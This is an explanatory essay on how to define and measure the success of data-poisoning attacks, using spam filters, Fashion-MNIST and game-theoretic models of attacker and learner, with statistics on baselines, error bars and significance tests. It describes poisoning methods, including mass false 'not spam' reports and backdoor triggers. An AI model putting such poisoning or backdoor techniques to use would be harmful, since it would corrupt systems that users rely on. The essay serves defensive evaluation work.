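# Defining success for data-poisoning attacks on learning systems

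## Poisoning attacks and a learner's normal performance

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning system's training data to change what the system learns. An attacker may add, alter or remove examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generates detection signatures for computer worms. Work on spam filters followed in 2008, and later studies covered malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. To decide whether an attack succeeded, an observer has to compare the poisoned system with the same system trained on the data it would have had without the attacker, but this second system usually does not exist.

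### A spam filter that learns from its users

Suppose a mail provider wants to separate spam from legitimate mail, which spam researchers call ham. The provider gathers 10,000 messages that people have already labeled as spam or ham. An algorithm uses this training set to produce a model, here a filter that labels new messages. The learner is the algorithm together with the party that runs it, so it includes the provider's habits of collecting and cleaning mail. To measure how well the filter works, the provider runs it on a test set of another 1,000 labeled messages that were not used in training. The filter's accuracy is the share of test messages it labels correctly.

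Spam changes from month to month, so the provider retrains the filter every week, using fresh labels from users who report messages as spam or not spam. Spammers also have accounts and can submit false reports, each of which puts a wrong label into the next training set if it gets through. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes groups that marked masses of spam in Gmail as "not spam", and reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

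A spammer can also leave the training data alone and disguise a single message. Bursztein describes a spammer who packed reputable web domains into a part of the email that Gmail did not display. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, when the model already exists and the attacker alters only the input. The difference matters for measurement because a poisoning attack changes the filter that every user's mail passes through, while an evasive message leaves the filter unchanged.

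NIST's glossary defines data poisoning as a poisoning attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The main text specifies that the adversary inserts or modifies samples, which leaves out deletion. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* also counts erasing part of a dataset. This wider definition is more useful because a spam filter trained without a certain kind of legitimate email may well misclassify it later.

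### What the attacker wants

Surveys sort poisoning attacks by goal, and they mostly agree on three. NIST took its own classes from the goal-based framework in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022).

An attacker may want to lower a model's accuracy on all samples so that it becomes unusable. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and others call it an indiscriminate or untargeted attack. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave an early demonstration on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They added spam full of everyday words to an initial training set of 10,000 messages, and the filter came to associate those words with spam. With 101 such messages, about 1% of the enlarged set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate email that they judged most users would gain nothing from keeping it on.

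The attacker may instead care about one prediction. NIST defines targeted poisoning as an attack that changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the victim's spam folder. The bid is the target example, and the contractor doesn't care how the filter classifies any other mail.

The remaining goal is to plant a trigger. NIST defines a backdoor poisoning attack as one that causes a model to perform a behaviour the adversary chose whenever an input follows a particular pattern. A spammer might train the filter to treat any message containing a certain odd phrase as legitimate, then put that phrase in every advertisement. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the later input, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* uses this requirement to distinguish backdoors from the other attacks. Researchers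 usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Unchanged overall accuracy means the saboteur has failed, but it is part of the contractor's plan. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that both targeted and backdoor attacks aim to preserve performance on clean data, so that the system appears to work normally for most of its users. If the contractor's target is one of 1,000 test messages, misclassifying it changes accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. According to NIST, a defender can usually detect availability poisoning, the saboteur's attack, by monitoring standard performance metrics, because the drop is large, though NIST gives no figure for it.

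The terminology has changed over the years, which can mislead readers who compare papers. Nelson and colleagues used "availability" for attacks that make a filter block legitimate email and "integrity" for attacks that let spam through, so they classed the contractor's attack on one bid as a targeted availability attack. NIST, by contrast, classifies targeted poisoning as an integrity violation.

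### The filter that would have been

The clean baseline, Q, is the learner's performance when nobody has tampered with its data. The attacked performance, Q_A, is the same measure after training on tampered data. For an attack on overall accuracy, the obvious measure of damage is Q − Q_A.

Q is the counterfactual performance of the same learner, with the same algorithm, settings and cleaning steps, on the data it would have had without the attack. An experimenter who planted the poison can measure Q by removing the poison and training again, but a mail provider under attack cannot, because it does not know which reports were false. Bursztein recommends that the provider compare the new filter with last week's, or require every new filter to do well on a fixed "golden" set of curated attacks and normal content. Both are sensible safeguards, but neither measures Q. Last week's filter also differs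 from this week's for reasons unrelated to an attack, such as a holiday season or a new kind of newsletter. The golden set tests whether the filter is good enough to launch, which it may be even after an attack has made it worse.

Even in the laboratory, "the data it would have had" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the attacker adds 2,000 poisoned messages to the provider's 10,000. The baseline could come from training on the 10,000 alone, or on 12,000 clean messages, with honest mail in place of the poison. The second baseline will tend to be higher because more data usually helps. In an invented but plausible example, accuracy is 94.0% with 10,000 clean messages, 94.5% with 12,000, and 94.2% with the poison mixed in. The attack has then raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points relative to the first baseline and lowered it by 0.3 relative to the second.

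Either baseline can be right, depending on what would have happened without the attacker. If the attacker's spam arrives on top of the ordinary mail, it would otherwise have been absent, so the natural comparison is the 10,000 messages alone. Nelson and colleagues built their control filter this way. If the provider instead pays a contractor for 2,000 labelled messages and the contractor cheats, an honest contractor would have delivered 2,000 good ones, so the right comparison is the larger clean set. The experimenter must then also choose in what respect the replacement messages match the poison. In one of the SpamBayes attacks, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the whole original dataset, so no 204 ordinary emails would match them in both number and length.

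When the attacker modifies examples that would have been in the training set anyway, the unmodified originals provide the baseline. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning methods, describes some image attacks of this kind, in which attackers alter clean "base images". The baseline is less clear for false spam reports. Without the spammer, the message might have entered the training set with the correct label, or it might not have entered because nobody reported it.

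The same problem arises when an attacker removes data. If an attacker deletes 1,000 of the 10,000 messages, the experimenter can compare the resulting filter with one trained on all 10,000, or with one trained after deleting 1,000 messages at random. The first comparison measures all the harm from the deletion, including any caused by having less training data, while the second isolates the harm from the attacker's choice of messages. An attacker who does no better than random deletion has still damaged the filter, but has shown no skill in choosing which messages to delete.

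### Why normal accuracy is a range

Settling on a baseline does not yet produce a single number. Measured accuracy varies for three reasons, even with no attacker in sight.

The test set is a sample, so the same filter would score differently on another 1,000 messages from the same mail stream, which would contain a few more or fewer hard cases. The training set is a sample too, and another 10,000 messages would yield a slightly different filter. Many learning algorithms also involve randomness in training. A neural network typically starts from random internal values and reads its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. SpamBayes has no such randomness, because it learns by counting how often each word occurs in spam and in ham, and those counts are the same every time.

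A standard formula covers the test set. Let p be the filter's true accuracy on the whole stream of mail, and let the test set hold n messages drawn independently from that stream. Each test is then a trial that comes out right with probability p, and a single trial has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent trials has variance p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

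standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice p is unknown, so the provider uses the measured accuracy instead. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 test messages, 0.7 points with 1,000 and 0.2 points with 10,000. Halving it requires four times as many messages. These figures assume that the messages are independent, but one spam campaign sends thousands of near-copies. A test set full of copies carries less information than one with the same number of independent messages.

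The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A filter that scores 95% on 1,000 messages gets an interval from about 93.6% to 96.4%. If the provider repeatedly drew test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the filter's true accuracy. The score from a second test set of the same size would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time on average, not 95%, because the second score has sampling error too. The interval also does not apply to next week's filter, which is trained on new data, and a score outside it does not prove that there was an attack.

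In their targeted experiment, Nelson and colleagues attacked 20 randomly chosen emails. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 12 of them (60%). With n = 20, the formula gives a standard error of 11 points and a rough 95% interval from 39% to 81%. The attack works on many messages, but 20 emails are too few to tell whether it succeeds two times in five or four times in five.

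There is no such shortcut for the other two sources of variation. An experimenter has to retrain on fresh training samples and with fresh random starts. Nelson and colleagues did part of this in their attack on the whole filter. They split their data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and rotated, so that both the training and test messages changed each round. Any two of the ten training sets still share most of their messages, so the results are not independent. Nelson and colleagues left error bars out of their graphs because "the variation on our tests was small". That is reasonable for an attack that ruins a filter, but it would not be for one that lowers accuracy by a point. Weak attacks are common. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing attacks with access only to the training data often fail against deep networks.

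All of this assumes a fixed learner and kind of data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which attack performance varied substantially with the training protocol, model architecture and dataset. Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019), in *Defending via strategic ML selection*, likewise observe that some datasets are difficult to attack while many others are open to manipulation. An attack that succeeds against one mail filter may therefore fail against another filter, or against the same filter trained on different mail.

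### What a definition has to settle

A claim that poisoning damaged a learner's performance is incomplete unless it states what data the unattacked baseline learner was trained on and how many times it was trained.

A definition of success should specify the margin by which an attack must change the learner's performance. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines how an attacker with 1% of the training data might cause "a 10% increase in test error", which could mean ten percentage points or a tenth more errors. For a filter that errs on 5% of its mail, an increase of ten percentage points would triple the error rate to 15%. A tenth more errors would raise it to 5.5%, which on 1,000 test messages is five extra mistakes and lies within one standard error. One way to set the margin is to draw an interval around Q and count the attack as successful when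 Q_A falls outside it.

Some poisoning attackers want to lower a model's accuracy, but an attacker who wants the model to make a particular decision may succeed even if its accuracy stays the same or rises.

Users, spammers and providers may measure an attack's effect differently. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, ham and "unsure", and Nelson and colleagues argue that ham in the unsure pile is nearly as bad for the user as ham in the spam folder, so counting only ham marked as spam would understate the harm. The spammer counts the advertisements that reach an inbox. If those advertisements make up a tiny share of the provider's test set, nearly all of them can start getting through where none did before, while the provider's accuracy hardly changes.

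## A game in which the attacker is paid for lost accuracy

Specifying what the attacker earns for each outcome makes the definition of success exact. Farchi and colleagues do this by treating poisoning as a game in which the learner pays the attacker. They aim to derive a defensive rule for choosing which parts of the data to learn from when some may have been tampered with. The rule depends on the payment, and their paper gives two versions of the payment. In the first, the attacker earns a fixed sum for corrupting a part of the data that the learner uses. In the second, the sum depends on how well the learner performs, and a learner that tries to pay as little as possible can end up with worse features than necessary.

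### One point for every match

A feature is one piece of information about an example, such as the number of links in an email. Features often overlap. An email with many links usually mentions many web domains too, so a spam filter that has one of these counts gains little from the other. Farchi and colleagues assume that the features fall into groups, B₁ to Bₖ, with features correlated within a group but not across groups. The learner and the attacker each pick one feature from every group, without knowing the other's picks. The learner trains only on the k features it picked, and the attacker corrupts the ones it picked.

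Wherever the two picks coincide, the learner pays the attacker 1. One side's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Write |Bᵢ| for the number of features in group i, and suppose both players pick at random, with every feature in a group equally likely. The chance that both land on one particular feature is (1/|Bᵢ|)². There are |Bᵢ| features on which they could meet, so the chance of a match somewhere in the group is

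|Bᵢ| × (1/|Bᵢ|)² = 1/|Bᵢ|

and the expected payment over all the groups is

1/|B₁| + 1/|B₂| + … + 1/|Bₖ|

These random choices form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If the learner keeps picking at random, it picks each feature in a group with probability 1/|Bᵢ|. The attacker therefore earns the same whether it picks at random or settles on one fixed feature per group, and no other plan does better. By the same argument with the roles swapped, the learner cannot lower its payment either.

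The paper's smallest example has four features in two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If the attacker corrupts 1 and 3 while the learner uses 2 and 3, the learner pays 1 because both picked feature 3. If both pick one feature from each group at random, they match in each group half the time, so the average payment is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Against this learner, an attacker who always corrupts 1 and 3 also averages 1. But if the learner departs from even odds, the attacker can earn more. For example, if the learner uses feature 1 in 60% of its training runs, an attacker who always corrupts feature 1 earns 0.6 from that group instead of 0.5.

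The protection comes entirely from the limit of one corrupted feature per group. An attacker who could corrupt both features in each pair would receive a payoff of 2 every time, however the learner randomised.

Choosing features at random also lowers accuracy unless the features in a group are interchangeable. Farchi and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, treating each of the 784 pixels as a feature. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 800 pictures and tested it on 200. With all the pixels, its accuracy was 78.6%, give or take 3 points. They then divided the pixels into groups, kept one random pixel per group and trained again. With about 200 or more groups, accuracy was comparable to the original, and with 250 to 300 groups it was about 77%.

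That is encouraging, but they drew a fresh random pixel for every picture, so the classifier never had to rely on one fixed pixel per group, whereas the learner in the game does. The groups were also small, averaging 2.8 pixels when there were 280 groups. By the formula above, the attacker can then expect to hit at least 100 of the 280 pixels in use. Larger groups would hide the learner's choice better, but accuracy fell when the groups got much larger.

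A payment of 1 per match also doesn't reflect how much harm the match does. The paper describes an attack that pulls the averages of two classes together. Suppose spam contains 8 links on average and legitimate mail contains 2, and the attacker replaces 10% of the data with messages that average 5 links, labeled at random. The averages move to 7.7 and 2.3. This might reduce the filter's accuracy a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much the two classes already overlapped, but the attacker receives 1 in both cases.

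### A payment that depends on quality

The second version allows the features in a group to differ in quality. Let a_l stand for the learner's whole set of picks and a_a for the attacker's. Q(a_l) is the clean baseline of a learner that uses those picks, and Q(a_l, a_a) is its attacked performance, Q_A for short. The learner now pays the attacker R(a_l, a_a), and Farchi and colleagues place two conditions on R:

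1. If the picks coincide in at least one group, R is greater than Q.
2. If they coincide nowhere, R equals Q.

They then propose a formula:

R = Q + (Q − Q_A)

The paper checks that the formula meets both conditions by assuming that a match always lowers performance and that performance stays the same without one. This excludes attacks that raise accuracy, which the paper discusses separately. Without a match, Q_A equals Q, so the bracket is zero and R = Q. With a match, Q_A is below Q, so the bracket is positive and R is greater than Q.

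An equilibrium still exists because each player has a finite number of options. It is much harder to compute, since with this payoff the game no longer splits into one small game per group. The learner has to consider every combination of picks, and ten groups of three features already give 59,049 combinations.

The conditions themselves have a more serious problem. Under the second condition, a learner that the attack misses entirely pays Q, its own clean accuracy. It pays 0.80 with features that give 80% accuracy, but only 0.60 with features that give 60%. A learner that minimizes its payment should therefore choose bad features, even when the attack never affects them.

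The conditions would make sense if Q were an error rate. An unattacked learner would then pay for its ordinary mistakes, and a successful attack would add to the bill. If we put the clean error, 1 − Q, in place of the first Q in the formula, we get

(1 − Q) + (Q − Q_A) = 1 − Q_A

which is simply the error rate after the attack. But Q in the paper is quality, which attacks lower, so the published formula works out to 2Q − Q_A instead.

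### Whether Q can drop out

Farchi and colleagues note that they could equally have subtracted Q from the reward, leaving Q − Q_A, because "the utility is invariant under affine transformation". An affine transformation multiplies every payoff by the same positive number and adds the same constant. A player promised an extra 10 dollars whatever happens has no reason to act differently.

Q is not a constant of that kind, since it depends on which features the learner picks. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, studies what can be added to a player's payoff in a simultaneous-move game without changing the player's best replies, the choices that serve the player best given what the others do. The added amount may vary with the opponents' choices, which the player cannot influence, but not with the player's own choice. Tewolde proves that,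 among transformations that change each player's payoff outcome by outcome, only those of this form preserve best replies in every game.

The remark is therefore correct from the attacker's side. The attacker cannot affect a_l, so Q(a_l) adds a constant to its payoff, and its best replies are the same with or without that term. The learner, however, does control a_l. Subtracting Q(a_l) from the learner's loss in the game lowers that loss more for good features than for bad ones, which may change the learner's best reply.

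If all the features in a group were equally good, Q would be the same for every choice and the subtraction would be harmless. The features are equally good in the first version of the game, but the second version is meant for features that are not.

Tewolde's theorem implies that such a change can alter the best replies in at least one game, but not necessarily in every game. We need an example to see whether it does so in this one.

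### Two features, three rewards

The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Farchi and colleagues. One group has two features. Feature 1 gives 80% accuracy when clean and 65% when corrupted. Feature 2 gives 60% when clean and 58% when corrupted. The learner uses one feature, and the attacker corrupts one. The learner then pays the attacker according to one of three rewards: the published 2Q − Q_A, the relative reward Q − Q_A, or the absolute reward 1 − Q_A.

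| Learner uses | Attacker corrupts | Q | Q_A | 2Q − Q_A | Q − Q_A | 1 − Q_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Feature 2 | Feature 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Feature 2 | Feature 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Under the published reward, 2Q − Q_A, which the learner tries to minimize, the attacker receives 0.95 or 0.80 if the learner uses feature 1 and 0.60 or 0.62 if it uses feature 2, depending on whether the attacker corrupts the feature. The learner uses feature 2 because the reward is lower whatever the attacker does. The attacker then corrupts feature 2 because this raises its reward from 0.60 to 0.62. Final accuracy is 0.58, the lowest in the table.

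**The relative reward, Q − Q_A.** Here no pair of fixed choices is stable, because the learner wants to avoid the corrupted feature and the attacker wants to corrupt the one in use. Both have to randomise. Let p be the probability that the learner uses feature 1. Corrupting feature 1 earns the attacker 0.15p on average, and corrupting feature 2 earns it 0.02(1 − p). In equilibrium these must be equal, since otherwise the attacker would always corrupt the more profitable feature and the learner would move away from it. Solving 0.15p = 0.02(1 − p) gives p = 2/17, or about 12%. The same calculation gives the attacker's probability of corrupting feature 1, also 2/17. The learner pays about 0.018 on average, and its expected accuracy is

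(2/17 × 0.80) + (15/17 × 0.60) − 0.018 ≈ 0.61

Under the absolute reward, 1 − Q_A, the learner loses 0.35 or 0.20 with feature 1, depending on what the attacker does, and 0.40 or 0.42 with feature 2. Feature 1 now gives the smaller loss whatever the attacker does, so the learner chooses it. The attacker corrupts feature 1, and final accuracy is 0.65.

The features, the attack and the attacker's best replies are the same in all three games, but the learner's accuracy ranges from 0.58 to 0.65. Under the relative reward, the learner uses the 60% feature about 88% of the time, although feature 1 is more accurate even after the attacker corrupts it.

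The reason becomes clear if we measure losses from the best available clean accuracy, here 0.80. A learner can lose 0.80 − Q by choosing a worse feature, and a further Q − Q_A by being attacked. Apart from a constant, the absolute reward is the sum of these two losses. The relative reward includes only the second, so it ignores the accuracy the learner gives up through its choice of feature. The published formula subtracts the first loss from the second, so the accuracy the learner gives up reduces the attacker's reward.

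In an extreme case, a two-class filter that relies on a feature carrying no information about the label would be 50% accurate on balanced data. Corrupting that feature might well do no further damage, in which case using it would be a perfect defence under the relative reward.

Relative and absolute rewards sometimes lead to the same play. Suppose that corruption reduced feature 1's accuracy to 0.50 instead of 0.65, below that of a clean feature 2. Then neither game would have a stable pair of fixed choices, and in both the learner would use feature 1 with probability 1/16 and get an expected accuracy of about 0.59. Under 2Q − Q_A, the learner would still always pick feature 2 and get 0.58. In games like this, with two features of unequal quality, the relative and absolute rewards lead to different play when the better feature under attack is at least as good as the other feature when clean.

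The game can still reward the attacker for damage if it is not zero-sum. The attacker receives Q − Q_A and the learner receives Q_A. By Tewolde's result, this game has the same equilibria as the one with the absolute reward. In the example, the attacker receives 0.15, the learner keeps 65% accuracy, and neither gains by changing its choice. The relative drop is a reasonable measure of the damage the attacker did, but the learner should not use it to choose features.

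### What other poisoning games pay

Farchi and colleagues describe their work as an early-stage study. Later poisoning games have mostly used absolute rewards. Several of these games concern federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines the results.

*Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2023) describes one such game, in which the clients are radio sensors that learn to tell two kinds of wireless signal apart. The attacker chooses which clients to poison, and the server chooses which to admit. The server's reward is the final accuracy minus a cost for each client it admits. The attacker's reward is the negative of that accuracy, minus a cost for each client it poisons. The choice of reward matters because the server's decision changes the clean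 baseline. For a given number of poisoned clients, accuracy rises as more clients join. If the server were judged only by the accuracy lost to poisoning, it could avoid any loss by admitting no clients.

The same paper describes the attacker's reward as the classification error in its text, but defines it as minus the accuracy in its equations. The two differ by exactly 1 in every outcome, so this affine transformation really is harmless and changes nobody's best choice.

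Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026), in *StratFL*, also leave out the clean baseline, and replace accuracy with loss, which grows as a model's predictions get worse. The server weights each client's contribution to minimise the combined model's loss. The attacker tries to maximise that loss minus a penalty, which represents the risk of detection and grows as the server takes weight away from the clients the attacker controls. Each side computes the loss on its own private data, so the two may get different figures for the damage done by the same attack, even though both use an absolute measure. In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023), the defender's reward in each round is likewise the negative of the expected loss of the next shared model.

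Some defences discard suspicious data, which makes the learner's self-inflicted loss hard to overlook. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a filter that removes training points too far from the centre of the data. A stricter filter catches more poison but also discards more genuine examples. The attacker's reward is the damage done by the poison that survives, plus a term Γ for the accuracy the defender loses by removing genuine data. This is again the absolute reward, measured from the unfiltered, unattacked learner. Without Γ, the defender could tighten the filter until no harmful poison got through, with no penalty for the accuracy lost.

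With Γ included, Ou and Samavi find that the defender should vary the filter's strictness at random. They tested this on 4,601 emails, with an attacker who could manipulate 20% of the training data. A filter that switched between removing 5.8% and 15.7% of the points gave 85.6% accuracy, and one with three settings gave 86.1%. Both beat every fixed setting they tried. The test set had 1,381 emails, which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the advantage of three settings over two could easily be due to chance. They estimated the cost terms from their results with fixed filters, and left open whether the estimates would apply to other data.

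Crediting the attacker with Γ may look odd, since the defender inflicts that loss on itself. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counts the loss only against the defender. A data collector trims extreme values and receives −P − T, where P is the damage from poison and T is the accuracy lost by trimming honest values. The attacker receives only P. In a single round with simultaneous moves, also crediting the attacker with T would not change the equilibrium as long as T depends only on the collector's choice, for the reason Tewolde gives.

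Whether the attacker's payoff includes T, the accuracy lost to trimming, matters when the game is repeated. Fu and colleagues compare an outcome in which the attacker poisons mildly and the collector trims lightly with one in which both act aggressively. Both sides do better in the mild outcome, because heavy trimming reduces accuracy without benefiting the attacker. They argue that repeated play can sustain the mild outcome. If the attacker also gained T, as in a zero-sum game, no outcome could be better than another for both sides, so they would have no reason to cooperate.

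A defender's payoff can sometimes safely omit clean accuracy. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles that learn to recognise false safety messages. The attacker's payoff is the probability that a suitably altered malicious message passes as benign, minus the cost of attacking. The defender's payoff is the reduction in that probability, minus the cost of defending. They leave clean accuracy out of the defender's payoff because it was comparable with and without the defence in their experiments. If another defence lowered clean accuracy by three points, the same payoff would not reflect the loss.

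Subtracting the baseline, meaning the loss without an attack, is also harmless when the learner has only one way to train. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) models people who make tiny changes to their images before publishing them, so that models trained on them without permission perform badly. These people move first and want a high loss on unaltered images. The learner then fits its model to the altered images, which are all it has. A related game in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* has the same order of moves, but the attacker adds a small amount of poisoned data to an untouched training set. Both games use the absolute loss. For a given learner and clean dataset, the unattacked loss is fixed, so subtracting it would change nobody's choice.

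Loss has its own problem, however, because the usual measure, cross-entropy, has no upper limit, as Liu and colleagues point out. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Suppose a spam filter gets one message in ten wrong. If it gave the correct label a probability of 0.4 on each of those messages, the loss on each is about 0.9. If it gave the correct label a probability of 0.0001, the loss is about 9.2. The filter is 90% accurate in both cases, but if the attacker's payoff is measured by loss, those messages contribute ten times as much to it in the second case. To make the optimisation manageable, they replaced cross-entropy in the attacker's payoff with a bounded substitute.

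A paper's wording can obscure which reward its game uses. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies attacks on the inputs of trained models rather than poisoning, but its defender faces a similar choice between a protected model and an ordinary one. The paper sets the attacker's utility at one minus the accuracy under attack and describes it as "accuracy degradation", which suggests a drop from the clean baseline. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the protected models averaged 87.7% accuracy without an attack and the ordinary ones 94.0%. Suppose an attack brought a protected model down to 80% and an ordinary one down to 83%. The protected model would have lost 7.7 points and the ordinary one 11, so a defender who chose the model with the smaller drop would pick the protected one, even though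 it is three points less accurate under attack.

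## Judging an attack against the normal range of accuracy

A payoff lets both players compare outcomes, but it doesn't settle which outcomes count as successful attacks. For that, Farchi and colleagues add a cut-off. They treat a learning algorithm's performance as a random variable, so they replace the single number Q with an interval

I = [Q − ε, Q + ε]

which covers the performance they expect once the model is in use. If the attacker's reward R falls inside the interval, the attack has failed, because performance is no different from what the learner expected anyway. If R falls outside, the attack has succeeded.

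It may seem odd to compare a reward with a range of accuracies. The comparison works because of the paper's particular formula, R = 2Q − Q_A, which gives

R − Q = Q − Q_A

R is therefore as far above Q as Q_A, the performance under attack, is below it. If Q is 0.80 and an attack lowers accuracy by 0.05 to 0.75, R is 0.85. The attack succeeds exactly when Q_A differs from Q by more than ε, so there is no need to calculate R.

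The same interval doesn't work for the relative reward, Q − Q_A. A null attack, a control run in which nobody tampers with anything, has a reward of 0. Since 0 lies far outside an interval such as 0.77 to 0.83, the null attack would count as a success. Using the relative reward requires subtracting Q from the interval too, which gives [−ε, ε].

The rule is two-sided, so a rise in accuracy of more than ε also counts as a success for the attacker. Farchi and colleagues themselves object to this, since a rise is probably good for the learner. All the examples below are falls in accuracy.

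### An unexplained plus or minus

Farchi and colleagues don't give a value for ε. The closest they come is the control run of their Fashion-MNIST experiment, where the classifier scored 0.786 ± 0.030 on 200 test pictures of clothing. They used this range to decide whether a classifier with fewer pixels was "comparable" to the original, so it seems natural to use it for attacks too, although they don't explain what the ± stands for.

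The formula for the standard error offers a clue. With an accuracy of 0.786 on 200 images, it gives

√(0.786 × 0.214 / 200) ≈ 0.029

so ± 0.030 is about one standard error. There is another clue in the accuracy itself. A score of 0.786 on 200 images would mean 157.2 correct answers, which no single test can produce. The figure is presumably an average over several tests, in which case 0.030 may be the standard deviation of their scores. Both readings make it a one-standard-error range, and a 95% range would be about twice as wide, ± 0.057.

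Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy to 0.74, which is about nine more mistakes on 200 images. With a tolerance of 0.030, the attack succeeds because 0.74 is below the normal range of 0.756 to 0.816, but it fails with a tolerance of 0.057, which widens the range to 0.729 to 0.843.

Farchi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.77 ± 0.013 for 250 to 300 groups of pixels. This interval probably measures only the spread between runs on the same test images, since 0.013 is less than half the standard error for 200 images. If those images happened to be easy, they were easy in every run, and the spread doesn't reflect that luck. An experimenter who used 0.013 as the tolerance and then tested the attacked model on new images would often mistake chance differences for successful attacks.

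### How often a null attack succeeds

Farchi and colleagues note that Q_A is also a random variable, and that this may call for another definition of success. In their formula for R, though, Q_A is the average performance under attack. If an experimenter knew both averages exactly, a null attack would give Q_A = Q and could never succeed. In practice, the experimenter usually has only one score for each model, and each score varies by chance.

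To see how much this matters, suppose that nobody attacks the clothing classifier. The experimenter tests it on 200 images, repeats the procedure with nothing tampered with, and tests the result on another 200. Each score has a standard error of 0.029. The variances of independent scores add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.029² + 0.029²) ≈ 0.041

The tolerance of 0.030 is only 0.73 of this standard deviation. For a normal distribution, about 46% of outcomes lie further than that from the mean, so nearly half of all null attacks would count as successful under the rule. The table gives the false-alarm rate for wider tolerances, and for an experimenter who has tested so many clean models that Q is practically certain.

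| Tolerance ε | False alarms, Q known exactly | False alarms, Q from one 200-image test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 30% | 46% |
| 0.057 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.080 | 0.6% | 5% |

If each model is tested once, keeping false alarms to 5% requires a tolerance of about 0.080. Accuracy would have to fall below 0.706 before the attack counted as a success, so the fall to 0.74 is well within the tolerance. Even this tolerance is optimistic, because the calculation includes only the variation from the choice of test images. Training on a different 800 pictures would add more variation.

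### How many images it takes to see one point

A larger test set reduces the standard error. For a difference of one percentage point to reach 1.96 standard errors, each of the two independent tests needs

n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.786 × 0.214 / 0.01² ≈ 12,900 images

Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 pictures, so two tests of this size are feasible.

Even with 12,900 images, a test would often miss an attack whose true effect is to lower accuracy by one point. The measured drop is as likely to be below one point as above it, so the test would detect the attack only about half the time. Researchers therefore also choose a power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, commonly 80%. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so each test needs about 26,400 images. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation. Its documentation cites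 an earlier finding that typical-sized test sets in language research are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

A more basic problem with taking ε from the standard error is that the tolerance shrinks as the test set grows. An attack that lowers accuracy by two points would usually fail on 200 test images and succeed on 12,900, although it harms users equally in both cases. The standard error helps to determine whether an attack changed the model's accuracy, but whether the change is big enough to matter depends on what the model is for. If a mail provider filters a million messages a day, a one-point loss means 10,000 more mistakes daily, which the provider may well care about.

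An experimenter can test whether an attack did enough damage to matter, and not just whether it did any, by choosing a margin beforehand on practical grounds and requiring the whole confidence interval for the fall in accuracy, Q − Q_A, to lie above it. For example, if the margin is two points and the measured fall on two tests of 12,900 images each is four points, with a 95% interval from three to five, the attack has succeeded. If the measured fall were 2.5 points, the interval would run from 1.5 to 3.5 and the result would be inconclusive, though the attack would almost certainly have done some damage.

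### Testing both models on the same images

Testing both models on the same images makes a small test set more informative. If the images happen to be hard, they are hard for both models, so much of that chance variation cancels out when their accuracies are compared. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever feasible.

For right-or-wrong answers, the standard method is McNemar's test. It ignores the images that both models get right and those that both get wrong, because they don't show which model is better. Let b be the number of images that only the clean model gets right and c the number that only the poisoned model gets right. If the attack did nothing, each of these b + c images is equally likely to be counted in b or in c.

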